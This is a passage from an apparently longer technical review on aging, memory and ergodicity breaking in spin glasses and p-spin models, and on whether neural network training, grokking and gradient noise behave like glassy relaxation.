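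Jonason and colleagues also tested the cooling rate. They cooled the sample from about 17 to 12 kelvin at three speeds, the fastest taking about two minutes and the slowest more than five hours. The slowly cooled sample started with a lower susceptibility and looked somewhat older, but all three curves converged towards the same value. When they varied the speed only between 17 and 14 kelvin and crossed the last two kelvin quickly each time, the difference disappeared, so the extra time spent at the higher temperatures had no effect.

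Not all disordered materials behave this way, and the behavior may be peculiar to spin glasses. In lithium-doped potassium tantalate, a crystal with disordered electric dipoles, the apparent final value depends strongly on the cooling rate, and the time spent near the transition matters most. Ordinary barrier crossing would produce that pattern, because systems cross barriers faster at higher temperatures.

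One explanation of rejuvenation is temperature chaos, meaning that the most probable configurations are sensitive to small changes in temperature. If the patterns favoured at 12 and 9 kelvin have little in common over long distances, hours at 12 kelvin bring the sample no closer to equilibrium at 9. But the new patterns should then destroy the old ones as they grow, and the memory effect shows that the old ones survive. Jonason and colleagues concluded that a sample out of equilibrium must contain several kinds of domain at once, though they added that the equilibrium phase could still be unique.

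Another explanation relies on the sizes of the regions that rearrange and doesn't require the favoured large-scale pattern to change. Bouchaud (1999), in *Aging in glassy systems*, argues that larger regions have higher barriers, so rearrangement times vary over a huge range. When the spin glass is cooled from 12 to 9 kelvin, large regions freeze in the pattern they have reached, while small regions start to adjust to the new temperature and produce fresh aging. When it is reheated, the small regions quickly return to equilibrium at 12 kelvin and the large ones continue from where they stopped.

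For many years, simulations were too short to test these ideas. *Rejuvenation and Memory in model Spin Glasses in 3 and 4 dimensions* put experimental times at about $10^8$ times those of typical simulations. The Janus Collaboration built special-purpose computers to close the gap, and *Nonequilibrium spin glass dynamics from picoseconds to 0.1 seconds* (2008) reported a simulated quench that halved it on a logarithmic scale. A successor machine, Janus II, reached simulated times long enough to show both memory and rejuvenation in a standard spin-glass model, as Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026) recount in *DYNAMITE*. The model therefore needs no extra ingredient to produce these effects, and earlier simulations failed to show them because they covered too little time.

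The Janus papers listed in *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024) give some support to both explanations. A 2021 paper found temperature chaos in samples still out of equilibrium, and a 2023 paper concluded that memory and rejuvenation depend on more than one length scale.

### Weak and strong ergodicity breaking

These experiments show what the bulk response retains of a protocol. Whether the spins themselves retain anything of an earlier configuration is a separate matter, which theorists study with the two-time correlation

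$$C(t_w + t,\, t_w) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(t_w + t)\, s_i(t_w) .$$

The overlap compares a sample's configuration at time $t_w$ with its configuration a time $t$ later. If the overlap falls to zero, the sample has lost all trace of its configuration at $t_w$.

Bouchaud (1992), in *Weak ergodicity breaking and aging in disordered systems*, proposed a simple picture of how a system could forget every configuration and still never reach equilibrium. The system hops between traps, which are metastable states with widely varying lifetimes. The probability that a trap lasts longer than $u$ is

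$$P(\tau > u) = \left( \frac{t_0}{u} \right)^{x} .$$

If trap depths $B$ are exponentially distributed with mean $T_0$, the escape formula $\tau = t_0 e^{B/T}$ gives this law with $x = T/T_0$. When $x$ is 1 or less, the average lifetime is infinite, even though the system eventually escapes any given trap.

An infinite average produces aging because the longest stay so far takes up a sizeable share of the elapsed time. With $x = 1/2$, for example, the longest of $n$ stays typically lasts about $n^2 t_0$, so visiting ten times as many traps takes about a hundred times as long. If each hop leads to a trap chosen at random, a system that has been cold for an hour has an even chance of staying in its present trap for the whole of the next hour, and the same holds for a year. The probability of staying for a hundred times the system's age is about 6 per cent, and it approaches zero for longer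 times.

This is weak ergodicity breaking. The system explores more and more slowly, never settles, and eventually forgets any configuration it has passed through:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} C(t_w + t,\, t_w) = 0 \quad \text{for every } t_w .$$

In strong ergodicity breaking, the limit stays above zero, so the system always partly resembles its past state. Both definitions take the number of spins to infinity before taking time to infinity, because any finite magnet above absolute zero eventually loses all resemblance to its past.

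Whether aging continues forever depends on how the trap depths are distributed. Monthus and Bouchaud (1996), in *Models of traps and glass phenomenology*, found that an exponential distribution gives a true transition from a liquid to an aging phase. For many other distributions the aging is "interrupted", meaning it stops after a finite but possibly very long time. An experiment that ends before then cannot distinguish interrupted aging from endless aging.

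### The spherical p-spin model

Bouchaud assumed that the system has traps. To find out whether interacting spins behave as if trapped without that assumption, theorists studied the spherical $p$-spin model, the same one that Choromanska and colleagues derived from a network's loss. Its energy is a sum of products of $p$ spins, with each product multiplied by a random coupling of variance $p!/(2N^{p-1})$. The $N$ spins are real numbers whose squares add up to $N$. Each spin drifts in the direction that lowers the energy, while random thermal noise also moves it.

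In *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, Cugliandolo and Kurchan solved this motion in 1993 for $p$ of 3 or more. For infinitely many spins, the motion reduces to two equations linking the correlation $C$ to the response, which is the effect of a small field at an earlier time on the spins now. From a random start at low temperature, the correlation falls in two stages. It first drops from 1 to a plateau $q$, in a time that does not depend on the system's age. During this stage the motion looks just like equilibrium. Then it falls slowly from the plateau to zero:

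$$C(t, t') = q \left( \frac{t'}{t} \right)^{\nu} , \qquad 0 < \nu < 1 .$$

The correlation depends only on the ratio of the two times, so a system twice as old takes twice as long to lose the same amount of correlation. This is aging with weak ergodicity breaking, and it follows from the motion of the spins without assuming any traps.

The same solution gives the temperature at which the slow stage appears. The plateau satisfies

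$$\frac{1}{p-1} = \frac{p}{2T^2}\, q^{\,p-2} (1-q)^2 ,$$

and a second number,

$$x = \frac{(p-2)(1-q)}{q} ,$$

measures how far the slow motion departs from equilibrium, where it would be 1. (It is unrelated to the $x$ of the trap model.) Setting $x = 1$ gives $q = (p-2)/(p-1)$, which is $1/2$ for $p = 3$. Putting this into the first equation gives $T^2 = 3/8$, or $T \approx 0.612$. Above this dynamical transition the system reaches equilibrium. Below it, a system with a random start ages forever, although the equilibrium free energy shows nothing unusual at that temperature.

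The model with $p = 2$ has a much simpler landscape, with only two minima, but it also ages, so aging alone is poor evidence for a landscape with many valleys. Cugliandolo and Dean found in *Full dynamical solution for a spherical spin-glass model* that only very particular starting configurations lead this model to equilibrium.

### Why a quench stalls without meeting a barrier

After a quench, the $p$-spin model slows down because fewer and fewer directions lead downhill, not because it gets stuck in a valley. The geometry of the energy landscape explains why these directions become scarce.

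Consider the stationary points, where the energy has no slope, and the curvature of the landscape in each of the roughly $N$ directions around them. A negative curvature means that the energy falls away in that direction. At a stationary point with energy $E$ per spin, the curvatures fill an interval centred on $-pE$ whose width does not depend on $E$. For $p = 3$ the lowest is

$$\lambda_{\min} = -3E - \sqrt{12} .$$

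The curvatures follow a semicircle distribution within the interval, so we can calculate the share that is negative. It is about 23 per cent at $E = -0.5$, 3 per cent at $-1$ and 0.6 per cent at $-1.1$, and it reaches zero at the threshold energy, $E = -\sqrt{4/3} \approx -1.155$. Almost all stationary points above this energy are saddles, from which the system can still descend, and almost all below it are minima, separated by barriers that grow in proportion to $N$.

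A quench from a hot start approaches the threshold from above. As the energy falls, ways down become rarer and less steep, so the descent slows. The system never has to climb, but it does not reach the isolated minima below the threshold in any time that does not grow with $N$. It stalls slightly above the model's lowest energy, which is about $-1.172$. Some directions at that level are almost flat, and the system can keep drifting along them. Physicists call these configurations threshold states, but Cugliandolo and Kurchan point out that the relevant ones change with time, so they do not confine the system as a true state would.

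The model thus contains both kinds of ergodicity breaking. A system that starts in one of the deep minima stays there, while one that starts hot wanders along the threshold and retains very little of its history. In *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019) explain that a system brought to equilibrium at any temperature above the dynamical transition and then quenched to absolute zero ends at the same threshold energy. Slow cooling therefore has no advantage over a sudden quench. Starting from equilibrium below the transition would make a difference, but no preparation can bring a large system to equilibrium there in a finite time.

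### Mixed models and the onset of memory

Folena and colleagues found that this picture is not typical of mean-field glasses, although many physicists had assumed it was for about twenty years. They studied a mixed model, whose energy adds three-spin and four-spin terms. Its dynamical transition is at $T = 0.805$ and its threshold energy is $-1.6905$. They prepared the system in equilibrium at a temperature $T$ and then let it descend at absolute zero. When $T$ was well above the transition, the system reached the threshold as usual. When $T$ was closer to the transition, but still above it, the system reached lower energies that depended on $T$. They estimated that this dependence begins when $T$ falls below an onset temperature of about 0.91.

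Preparation can matter in a mixed model because minima with almost flat directions exist over a range of energies, and a descent can end at any of them. In a pure model, with a single value of $p$, such minima exist at only one energy, because the energy alone fixes the centre of the curvature interval. The descent in the mixed model involves no barrier crossing, so preparation can matter without the mechanism to which physicists had attributed a similar effect in real glass-forming liquids. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2020), in *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model*, confirmed the onset in simulations of finite systems with two- and three-spin terms.

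Mixed models also differ from pure ones in temperature chaos, which is relevant to the experiments. In a pure model, changing the temperature never changes the order of the metastable states by free energy, so there is no temperature chaos. *A constrained TAP approach for disordered spin models* (2019) found such chaos in the mixed model.

The first calculations reached times of only about 2,500, too short to show whether the system would eventually lose its correlation with its starting configuration. Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi extended them to about a million in *Strong ergodicity breaking in dynamical mean-field equations for mixed p-spin glasses* (2025). They prepared the three-plus-four model just 0.1 per cent above the transition and quenched it. The correlation with the start levelled off at 0.658, but only after a time of about 10,000. The system showed strong ergodicity breaking.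 It was still aging, but within a region that shrank over time, and it retained a stronger resemblance to later configurations than to earlier ones.

It does not happen from every starting point. In *Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics*, Lang, Sachdev and Diehl (2025) located the change from strong to weak ergodicity breaking in the same model at 1.0377 times the transition temperature, or about 0.836, which is lower than the earlier estimate of 0.91 based on an approximate solution. They found such a change in every mixed model they studied, but in no pure model.

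The important case for a comparison with training is a completely random start, where the evidence has recently shifted. Folena and Zamponi (2023), in *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses*, followed mixed models from random starts up to a time of 1,500. The correlation with the start seemed to level off above zero, especially when the two interaction orders were far apart, and they suspected that no finite onset temperature exists. They also warned that the models might still forget their start at later times. This is hard to exclude because, in some of the models, they estimated that the correlation approaches its final value as time to the power $-0.27$. At that rate, reducing the remaining distance tenfold takes about 5,000 times as long.

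In *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026) calculated the infinite-time behaviour of these quenches. In every solution they found, the correlation with any fixed earlier time eventually falls to zero. The slow motion may involve several separate timescales or a continuous range of them, which helps to explain why shorter calculations seemed to show permanent memory. They did not assume this loss of memory, but they did assume that correlations on different timescales combine in the tree-like way found in Parisi's theory, that each timescale reaches a local equilibrium, and that the descent stops at the highest-energy solution available. Numerical tests agree with the predictions but approach them very slowly. The evidence therefore favours weak ergodicity breaking for mixed spherical models started from a random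 state, though this has not been proved.

It is less clear whether the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model stays correlated with its starting state. Folena and Zamponi cite simulations in which this correlation either stays above zero or decays much more slowly than expected, perhaps logarithmically.

### How long each kind of history lasts

| Kind of history | What it affects | How long the effect lasts |
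|---|---|---|
| Field during cooling | Magnetization | Fades ever more slowly; gone above $T_g$ |
| Cooling rate | Apparent age | Fades as the sample ages; only the last few kelvin count |
| Pause at one temperature | Response near that temperature | Survives long stays well below it; gone after heating above it |
| Random hot start | Configuration | Fades in the spherical models, without a fixed timescale |
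| Start in equilibrium just above the dynamical transition | Configuration and final energy | Permanent in mixed spherical models; fades in pure ones |

The first three rows describe real materials over hours or days. The last two describe infinite mean-field systems, where "permanent" means longer than any time that stays fixed as the number of spins grows. Nobody can check those two rows in an alloy, because that would require recording the direction of every spin at two different times.

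In the spherical models, the chance details of a random start determine where the system is at any given moment, but they do not confine it to one state. The system keeps drifting at a rate that depends on its age. It retains a permanent trace of its starting configuration only if that configuration already reflects the couplings, as one in equilibrium just above the transition does.

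## Whether training moves like a glass

After a quench, the spherical $p$-spin model ages, and its energy stalls slightly above the lowest value. If training is like such a quench, a network's weights should slow down in the same way, and its training loss should stall above the minimum. Physicists have tested both predictions by training networks and recording how the weights move.

### Minima in a narrow band

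In the late 1980s and early 1990s, engineers mostly worked with small networks, and training was unreliable. Researchers who later trained larger networks noticed that repeated runs performed about equally well, even though the loss seemed to have a great many local minima. To explain this, Choromanska and colleagues made simplifying assumptions that turned the loss into the energy of the spherical model. They could then use mathematicians' earlier counts of that energy's stationary points.

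For a network with $H$ layers of weights, almost all the minima of this model lie in a band. The upper edge of the band is at a loss of $-E_\infty$ per distinct weight, where

$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}} .$$

With three layers this is 1.633, the magnitude of the three-spin model's threshold energy, $-1.155$, in units smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. In the same units the lowest loss is about $-1.657$, so the band is about 1.5 per cent deep. The number of minima inside it grows exponentially with the size of the network. Training that behaves like a quench should therefore stop near the top of the band, in a minimum whose loss is only slightly above the lowest.

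Choromanska and colleagues compared this picture with real networks. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 neurons in a single hidden layer, on images of handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Each network started from its own random weights and trained for 200 passes through the data. They also ran 1,000 descents of the spin-glass model at each of several sizes. In both experiments, some small systems ended in poor minima, while the large ones finished with nearly equal losses. The network losses were measured on unseen images, so most minima of a large network perform about equally well.

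Training loss also predicted test loss less well in larger networks. The correlation between the two across runs fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500, so differences in training loss account for 58 per cent of the variance in test loss among the smallest networks and 17 per cent among the largest.

The spin-glass model predicts that large networks finish with similar losses, but many other models would too, because averages over many parts vary little in most large systems. Equal losses also don't make two networks equivalent, because two networks that each misread 2 per cent of the digits may misread different ones. The prediction that training stalls above the lowest loss is more specific to glasses.

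### How far the weights move

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested that prediction on four image-recognition networks. One had a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, one was a small fully connected network, one was a small convolutional network (whose neurons each respond to a patch of the image) and one was ResNet18, a standard design with 18 layers. They kept the learning rate constant and usually continued training long after the network had classified every training image correctly. To follow the motion, they measured the mean squared displacement of the $M$ weights between a waiting time $t_w$ and a later time:

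$$\Delta(t_w, t_w + t) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big( w_i(t_w) - w_i(t_w + t) \big)^2 .$$

In the spherical model this equals $2(1 - C)$, where $C$ is the two-time correlation, so the two measures are interchangeable there.

Training went through three stages. At first the loss hardly changed, and the displacement depended only on the elapsed time $t$. Then the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the weights aged, meaning that the longer training had lasted, the longer they took to move a given distance. The aging stopped when the loss came close to zero. Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided each displacement curve by the strength of the gradient noise at its waiting time, and the late curves then roughly coincided. They concluded that the weights were diffusing along the bottom of the landscape. The evidence is weaker for ResNet18, whose runs were too short to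 show the last stage clearly, and the curves matched less well for still larger networks.

The slow middle stage of training resembles the slowing of a glass, but it doesn't seem to involve crossing barriers. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons aged like the others, though it is modelled on a type that provably has no barriers if its hidden layer is large enough. The networks also got close to zero loss in an ordinary training run, whereas a spherical model with as many spins as they have weights would need an exponentially long time to reach its lowest energy. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowing to a growing number of almost flat directions, which also slow the $p$-spin model.

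Yet the networks, unlike the $p$-spin model, did not stall above the lowest loss. Their displacement curves also lacked the plateau that appears in a glass while the system stays close to one configuration. The spherical $p$-spin model therefore gives the wrong landscape for large networks, at least near the bottom.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues suspected that overparameterization was the reason, so they cut the hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10 and trained the network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The loss now levelled off well above zero. The displacement curves for different waiting times agreed at short times, but the longer the network had already trained, the later its curve rose, as in a glass. They conjectured a phase transition between an easy phase, in which large networks descend freely, and a hard, glassy phase for small ones, but results from a single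 small network cannot establish whether the change is sharp.

### A comparison with structural glasses

Window glass is a structural glass, a liquid whose molecules have almost stopped rearranging without forming a crystal. In *Do deep neural networks behave like structural glasses?*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) looked for the standard signs of such a glass in about 10,000 networks. Each network had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, and learned to tell odd digits from even ones.

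To measure how the weights moved, Kerr Winter and Janssen followed the full gradient and added random noise of the same strength to every weight, which gave the network a temperature they could set. They avoided stochastic gradient descent because its noise is unlike thermal noise. They then recorded how long a tenth of the weights took to move further than a chosen small distance. That distance is somewhat arbitrary, since weights have no natural scale like the diameter of a molecule.

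Networks with more than about 0.18 weights per training image, or roughly 10,800 weights for 60,000 images, could fit the data exactly. Some runs also included a penalty on large weights, proportional to the sum of their squares.

| Network | Relaxation time on cooling | Aging when cold | Trapping plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no penalty | Rises as $1/T$, then levels off | Yes | None |
| Small, with penalty | Rises as $1/T$, then levels off | Yes, more strongly | None |
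| Large, no penalty | Rises as $1/T$ throughout | None | None |

In a real glass, the relaxation time grows far faster than $1/T$ and appears to diverge at a temperature above zero. None of the networks did this. Free diffusion produces a rise of $1/T$, and in the small networks the rise levelled off because the slope of the landscape kept moving the weights after the noise had become negligible. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the networks lack a trapping plateau because their basins are irregular and much longer in some directions than in others, so cages have no typical size. Unexpectedly, they found that the weights did behave like molecules in a glass in one respect, dividing at low temperature into a mobile group and a nearly immobile one. In large networks, this happened with the digits but not with photographs.

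The lack of aging in Kerr Winter and Janssen's large networks is consistent with the aging that Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw in theirs. Kerr Winter and Janssen began measuring after a period of ordinary training, when the large networks were already near zero loss. Aging had also stopped by that stage in the earlier experiments.

Engineers often use a penalty, so it would be useful to know whether one makes a large network age. Aging is plausible because the penalty removes the flat regions at zero loss. However, Kerr Winter and Janssen measured the motion of only small penalized networks, so this remains untested in large ones.

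"Small" and "large" in these experiments are relative to the amount of training data. A language model with billions of weights would count as small if it had too much training data to fit exactly. None of the experiments included such a model, so we cannot tell from them whether it would count as small or large.

### Grokking as slow relaxation

A network sometimes changes a great deal after it has fitted its training data. In grokking, the network first gets every training example right while doing no better than chance on unseen ones. Much later, its test accuracy climbs abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers discovered this in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on modular arithmetic tasks such as finding the remainder when $x + y$ is divided by 67.

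Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare the early, rapid fall in training loss to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. In their analogy, the network that has memorized its training examples is the glass, and the later rise in test accuracy is its slow relaxation towards equilibrium.

To find out what equilibrium looks like, they estimated an entropy for a one-layer transformer,

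$$S(L, A) = \ln V(L, A) ,$$

where $V$ is the volume of weight space with training loss $L$ and test accuracy $A$. Random sampling would hardly ever find the rarer combinations. They therefore used a simulation that keeps a running estimate of the entropy and pushes the weights away from values of loss and accuracy it has already visited, until it covers them all evenly. They also put bounds on the weights so that the volumes were finite.

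At low training loss, weights that generalize took up far more volume than weights that only memorize. Entropy did not dip between the two, and the network could move from memorizing to generalizing without its training loss rising. An ordinary optimizer still spent a long time among the memorizing weights, far from equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to small gradients once the loss is low. On a harder task, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 67, even the highest-entropy weights generalized poorly, and the network never grokked.

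Two further experiments support the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to keep their overall size fixed, the delay between training and test accuracy mostly disappeared and training stayed close to equilibrium, as a slowly cooled liquid does. They also built an optimizer, WanD, that adds noise and favours losses it has visited less often. With WanD, the network generalized after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, even though the overall size of its weights grew to nearly six times the value fixed in the first experiment. Small weights are therefore not necessary for generalization on this task.

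The absence of a barrier is less certain than it looks, because the entropy describes a whole network by two numbers, its loss and its accuracy. Two sets of weights can match on both and still be far apart, so a smooth rise in volume does not prove that an easy path joins them. Rubin and colleagues had earlier found a barrier in two-layer networks and described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like freezing. Zhang and colleagues think differences in architecture and data explain the disagreement. If so, grokking may involve a barrier in some networks but not in others.

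### Branching copies and swapped weights

The entropy map shows where the network could go, but not how it moves. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, measured the motion of a one-layer transformer on the task $x^2 + y$ modulo 67, averaging over 20 runs of 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). They trained a network for a waiting time $t_w$, made copies of it and let the copies continue separately. The correlation between the weights of copies $a$ and $b$,

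$$q^{ab}(t, t_w) = \mathrm{corr}\big( W^a(t_w + t),\, W^b(t_w + t) \big) ,$$

measures how far they have drifted apart. Every gradient used the whole training set, so there was no batch noise, and the copies would have stayed identical without a disturbance. Chan and colleagues therefore added noise to the weights with a standard deviation of only $10^{-5}$, too little to change how well the network performed.

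When Chan and colleagues made the copies at the start of training, the correlation fell, levelled off while the networks were memorizing, and fell again around the time test accuracy rose. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for a long time. They interpret this dependence on waiting time as aging.

This loss of sensitivity is weaker evidence for a glass than aging in a magnet is, because it can also happen in systems that aren't glasses. If two balls roll into the same smooth bowl, a nudge separates them less the later it comes. The optimizer's steps were also shrinking. In a 20-epoch window, the weights moved about a hundredth as far after epoch 100 as they did at the start of training, and about a ten-thousandth as far by the end. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar loss of sensitivity when they compared small changes made early and late in ordinary training.

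Chan and colleagues also compared the length of the path with the distance it covered, using a fractal dimension that is 1 for a straight line and 2 for a random walk. After the network memorized its examples, the value dropped to about 1, and they describe the path as a narrow channel. A molecule trapped in a glass moves around within a small space, so a straight path looks more like a slow descent down a gentle slope. But the measure is automatically 1 without added noise, and the noise here was tiny.

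Their intervention is more informative. Physicists speed up simulations of glassy liquids by letting particles swap identities, which allows rearrangements that would take too long through ordinary motion. Chan and colleagues did the equivalent with weights. Whenever the path became nearly straight, they swapped the values of random pairs of weights within a layer, involving at most a few per cent of the layer. If a swap pushed the training loss above its initial value, they undid the swap.

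With this disturbance, test accuracy reached 99 per cent after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW, a standard optimizer that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adding random noise a thousand times stronger than the noise that separated the copies also shortened the delay. The network could evidently have reached the generalizing weights sooner than it did in ordinary training. But a disturbance could help either by carrying a network across nearly flat ground, as the glass account suggests, or by pushing it over a barrier.

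### Gradient noise as a temperature

Ordinary training has its own source of disturbance in the random choice of batches. For small learning rates, one can approximate stochastic gradient descent by

$$dW = -\nabla L(W)\, dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\; C(W)^{1/2}\, d\xi ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the number of examples in a batch, $d\xi$ a random kick and $C(W)$ the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Larger batches average out more of the noise. A higher learning rate covers the same distance in fewer steps, which leaves fewer independent errors to cancel. This is the reason for the usual estimate of the effective temperature, $T_{\mathrm{eff}} \propto \eta/B$. Huang and Deng list several limits to this rule. It fails for very large batches, and it leaves out momentum, a common method in which each step carries over a fraction $m$ of the previous one. Momentum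 adds a factor of $1/(1-m)$, which is 10 when $m = 0.9$.

If gradient noise acts like heat, it should carry networks over barriers at a rate given by the escape law for magnets. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that grokking is an escape of this kind. Ersoy and Wiesner tested the idea on a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters that had two features of the data to learn.

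The barrier in this network comes from a penalty on large weights. In a three-layer linear network, the penalty on a feature of strength $\lambda$ grows as $\lambda^{2/3}$, which rises very steeply from zero, while the improvement in fit at first grows only in proportion to $\lambda$. Learning a little of a feature therefore raises the total loss, even when learning most of it would lower the loss. A network that starts with none of the feature has to cross this barrier by chance.

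Ersoy and Wiesner first trained networks with a penalty just strong enough to remove the weaker feature, then lowered it to a level at which a network could keep both. Networks with fresh random weights learned both features at the lower penalty in about 10 epochs. The networks trained first at the higher penalty stayed trapped without the weaker feature for about 5,500 epochs, then suddenly learned it. Networks that started with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both, in two separate jumps.

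They then averaged the escape time over 50 seeds at each of five learning rates spanning a factor of ten, with the batch size fixed. Under the escape law, the logarithm of the escape time should be linear in $B/\eta$, and a linear fit gave $R^2 = 0.991$. In another experiment, they gave a trapped network only 25 training examples. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, which reproduces the usual grokking curve even though a linear network cannot memorize noisy examples.

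These experiments show that a barrier can produce a long delay followed by an abrupt improvement. They don't show that barriers cause the delay in ordinary grokking, since Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put the networks in the trap, and networks with random weights avoided it. Chan and colleagues also found a problem for the theory: their transformers grokked even though each gradient was computed from the whole training set, which left no gradient noise to drive an escape. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

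The size of the barrier is also puzzling. The slope of their line implies a barrier of 0.15, but they calculate a barrier of only about 0.003 for the easiest route out. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space. But in their formula, those directions multiply the escape time by a factor that does not depend on temperature, which would shift the line without making it steeper. An error in the temperature scale, which they had to estimate from the gradients, would be a simpler explanation.

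### Noise that depends on position and direction

Unlike thermal noise, gradient noise depends on the current weights, through $C(W)$, and this changes the escape law. Huang and Deng cite a result by Mori and colleagues that, for the squared loss, the barrier height in this law is a difference in the logarithm of the loss rather than in the loss itself.

A simplified calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. For the squared loss, the noise becomes weaker as the errors shrink. Suppose that the local temperature is proportional to the loss, $T = c\,\eta L / B$ for some constant $c$. The exponent in the escape law is then a sum over small rises in loss, each divided by the temperature at that point:

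$$\int_{L_{\min}}^{L_{\mathrm{top}}} \frac{dL}{T} = \frac{B}{c\,\eta} \ln \frac{L_{\mathrm{top}}}{L_{\min}} .$$

Climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 is the same increase as climbing from 1.00 to 1.01, but the exponent for the first climb is about 70 times as large. As the loss at the bottom approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit, however low the surrounding barriers are.

In this calculation the exponent is still proportional to $B/\eta$, so the logarithm of the escape time would be linear in $B/\eta$ whether or not the noise acted like heat. We therefore cannot tell from Ersoy and Wiesner's good fit which is the case. They acknowledge that the noise depends on position and argue that the relation stays linear near their minimum. A better test would compare barriers of equal height at different levels of loss.

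Gradient noise tends to be strongest in steeply curved directions, so it drives networks out of narrow valleys faster than out of wide ones of the same depth. Some researchers think the noise includes occasional very large kicks, which would make a valley's width matter more than its depth. Huang and Deng describe the evidence for this as disputed.

Under such uneven noise, the weights can keep circulating in a preferred direction after the loss levels off, which cannot happen in thermal equilibrium. The Boltzmann formula, with loss in place of energy, would therefore not generally give the share of training runs that end in each region.

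Uneven noise can break ergodicity by itself. Huang and Deng mention an exact solution for diagonal linear networks, a very simple kind of network, in which the true gradient noise breaks ergodicity but the usual approximation, uniform thermal noise, does not. Kerr Winter and Janssen found no trapping, but they used uniform noise, so their result does not show that training explores freely.

### Delay and confinement

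The comparison with a glass works best for networks too small to fit their data and for delayed generalization (grokking), and in both cases it mainly describes slow change. A network that groks eventually leaves its memorizing weights. Zhang and colleagues note that the time this takes varies from run to run, so if engineers stop all their runs at the same step, some networks may generalize while others still only memorize. Those networks would differ in how far they have progressed, and more training could remove the difference. More runs of the same length would give a better estimate of how many networks generalize by that step, but they would not show what the networks become later.

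Large networks that fit their data exactly have not shown the stalled loss or the trapping seen in a glass. Their weights can still depend permanently on their starting values, because the minimum of the loss is a flat region where training can stop at many different points.

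## How a network can keep its starting point without barriers

The smallest network that permanently remembers its starting weights has just two of them. Its output is a weighted sum of two inputs, $f(w, x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its only training example has input $(1, 1)$ and target 2. The loss is

$$L(w) = (2 - w_1 - w_2)^2 .$$

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example exactly. On a map of the loss, these pairs form a straight line along the bottom of a trough, and the bottom is perfectly level. A step of gradient descent is

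$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} + 2\eta\,(2 - w_1 - w_2) \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Both weights change by the same amount, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ never changes. The network moves straight across the trough to the bottom and stops there.

| Start | End | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
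| (3, 0) | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 3 |
| (−1, 5) | (−2, 4) | 2 | −6 |

The three networks give the same output on the training example but different outputs on the input $(1, -1)$, where the output is $w_1 - w_2$. No barrier separates them, because the loss is zero everywhere on the line between their end points. Training does not move the weights along that line because the loss has no slope there.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) defines a conservation law as a function of the weights that keeps its starting value throughout gradient flow (gradient descent in infinitely small steps) for every possible dataset. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ does not meet this definition, because it keeps its starting value only when all the training inputs are multiples of $(1, 1)$. Adding an example with input $(1, -1)$ would move the difference toward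 that example's target, and the network would lose the starting value.

### Why sampling noise does not help

Random batches might be expected to shake the weights along the bottom of the trough, but in linear regression they cannot. For an example with input $x_i$ and target $y_i$, the gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla \ell_i(w) = 2\,(w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i ,$$

which is a multiple of the input. The gradient of a batch is a sum of such multiples. As Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Direction Matters*, neither full gradient descent nor its stochastic version can therefore move the weights at right angles to all the training inputs. Which examples land in which batch affects the size and order of the steps, but gives them no component in the remaining directions.

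Both methods therefore find the exact fit closest to the starting weights, if they converge to an exact fit at all. From $(3, 0)$ that is $(2.5, -0.5)$, at a distance of 0.71, whereas $(1, 1)$ is 2.24 away. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves this for stochastic gradient descent with small enough steps. Two runs with the same starting weights then end at the same point, whatever the order of their data. The noise can still affect the route, so runs that stop early can differ. Wu and colleagues found that, with a moderate learning rate, stochastic gradient descent makes its final approach along the directions in which the data vary most, while full gradient descent does so along those in which they vary least.

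If thermal noise gave both weights independent random kicks of equal strength, $w_1 - w_2$ would drift along the flat bottom of the trough, and the network would gradually lose information about where it started. Unlike a cold magnet, the two-weight network has no barriers to hold it in place. It stays put only because its noise never pushes it along the trough.

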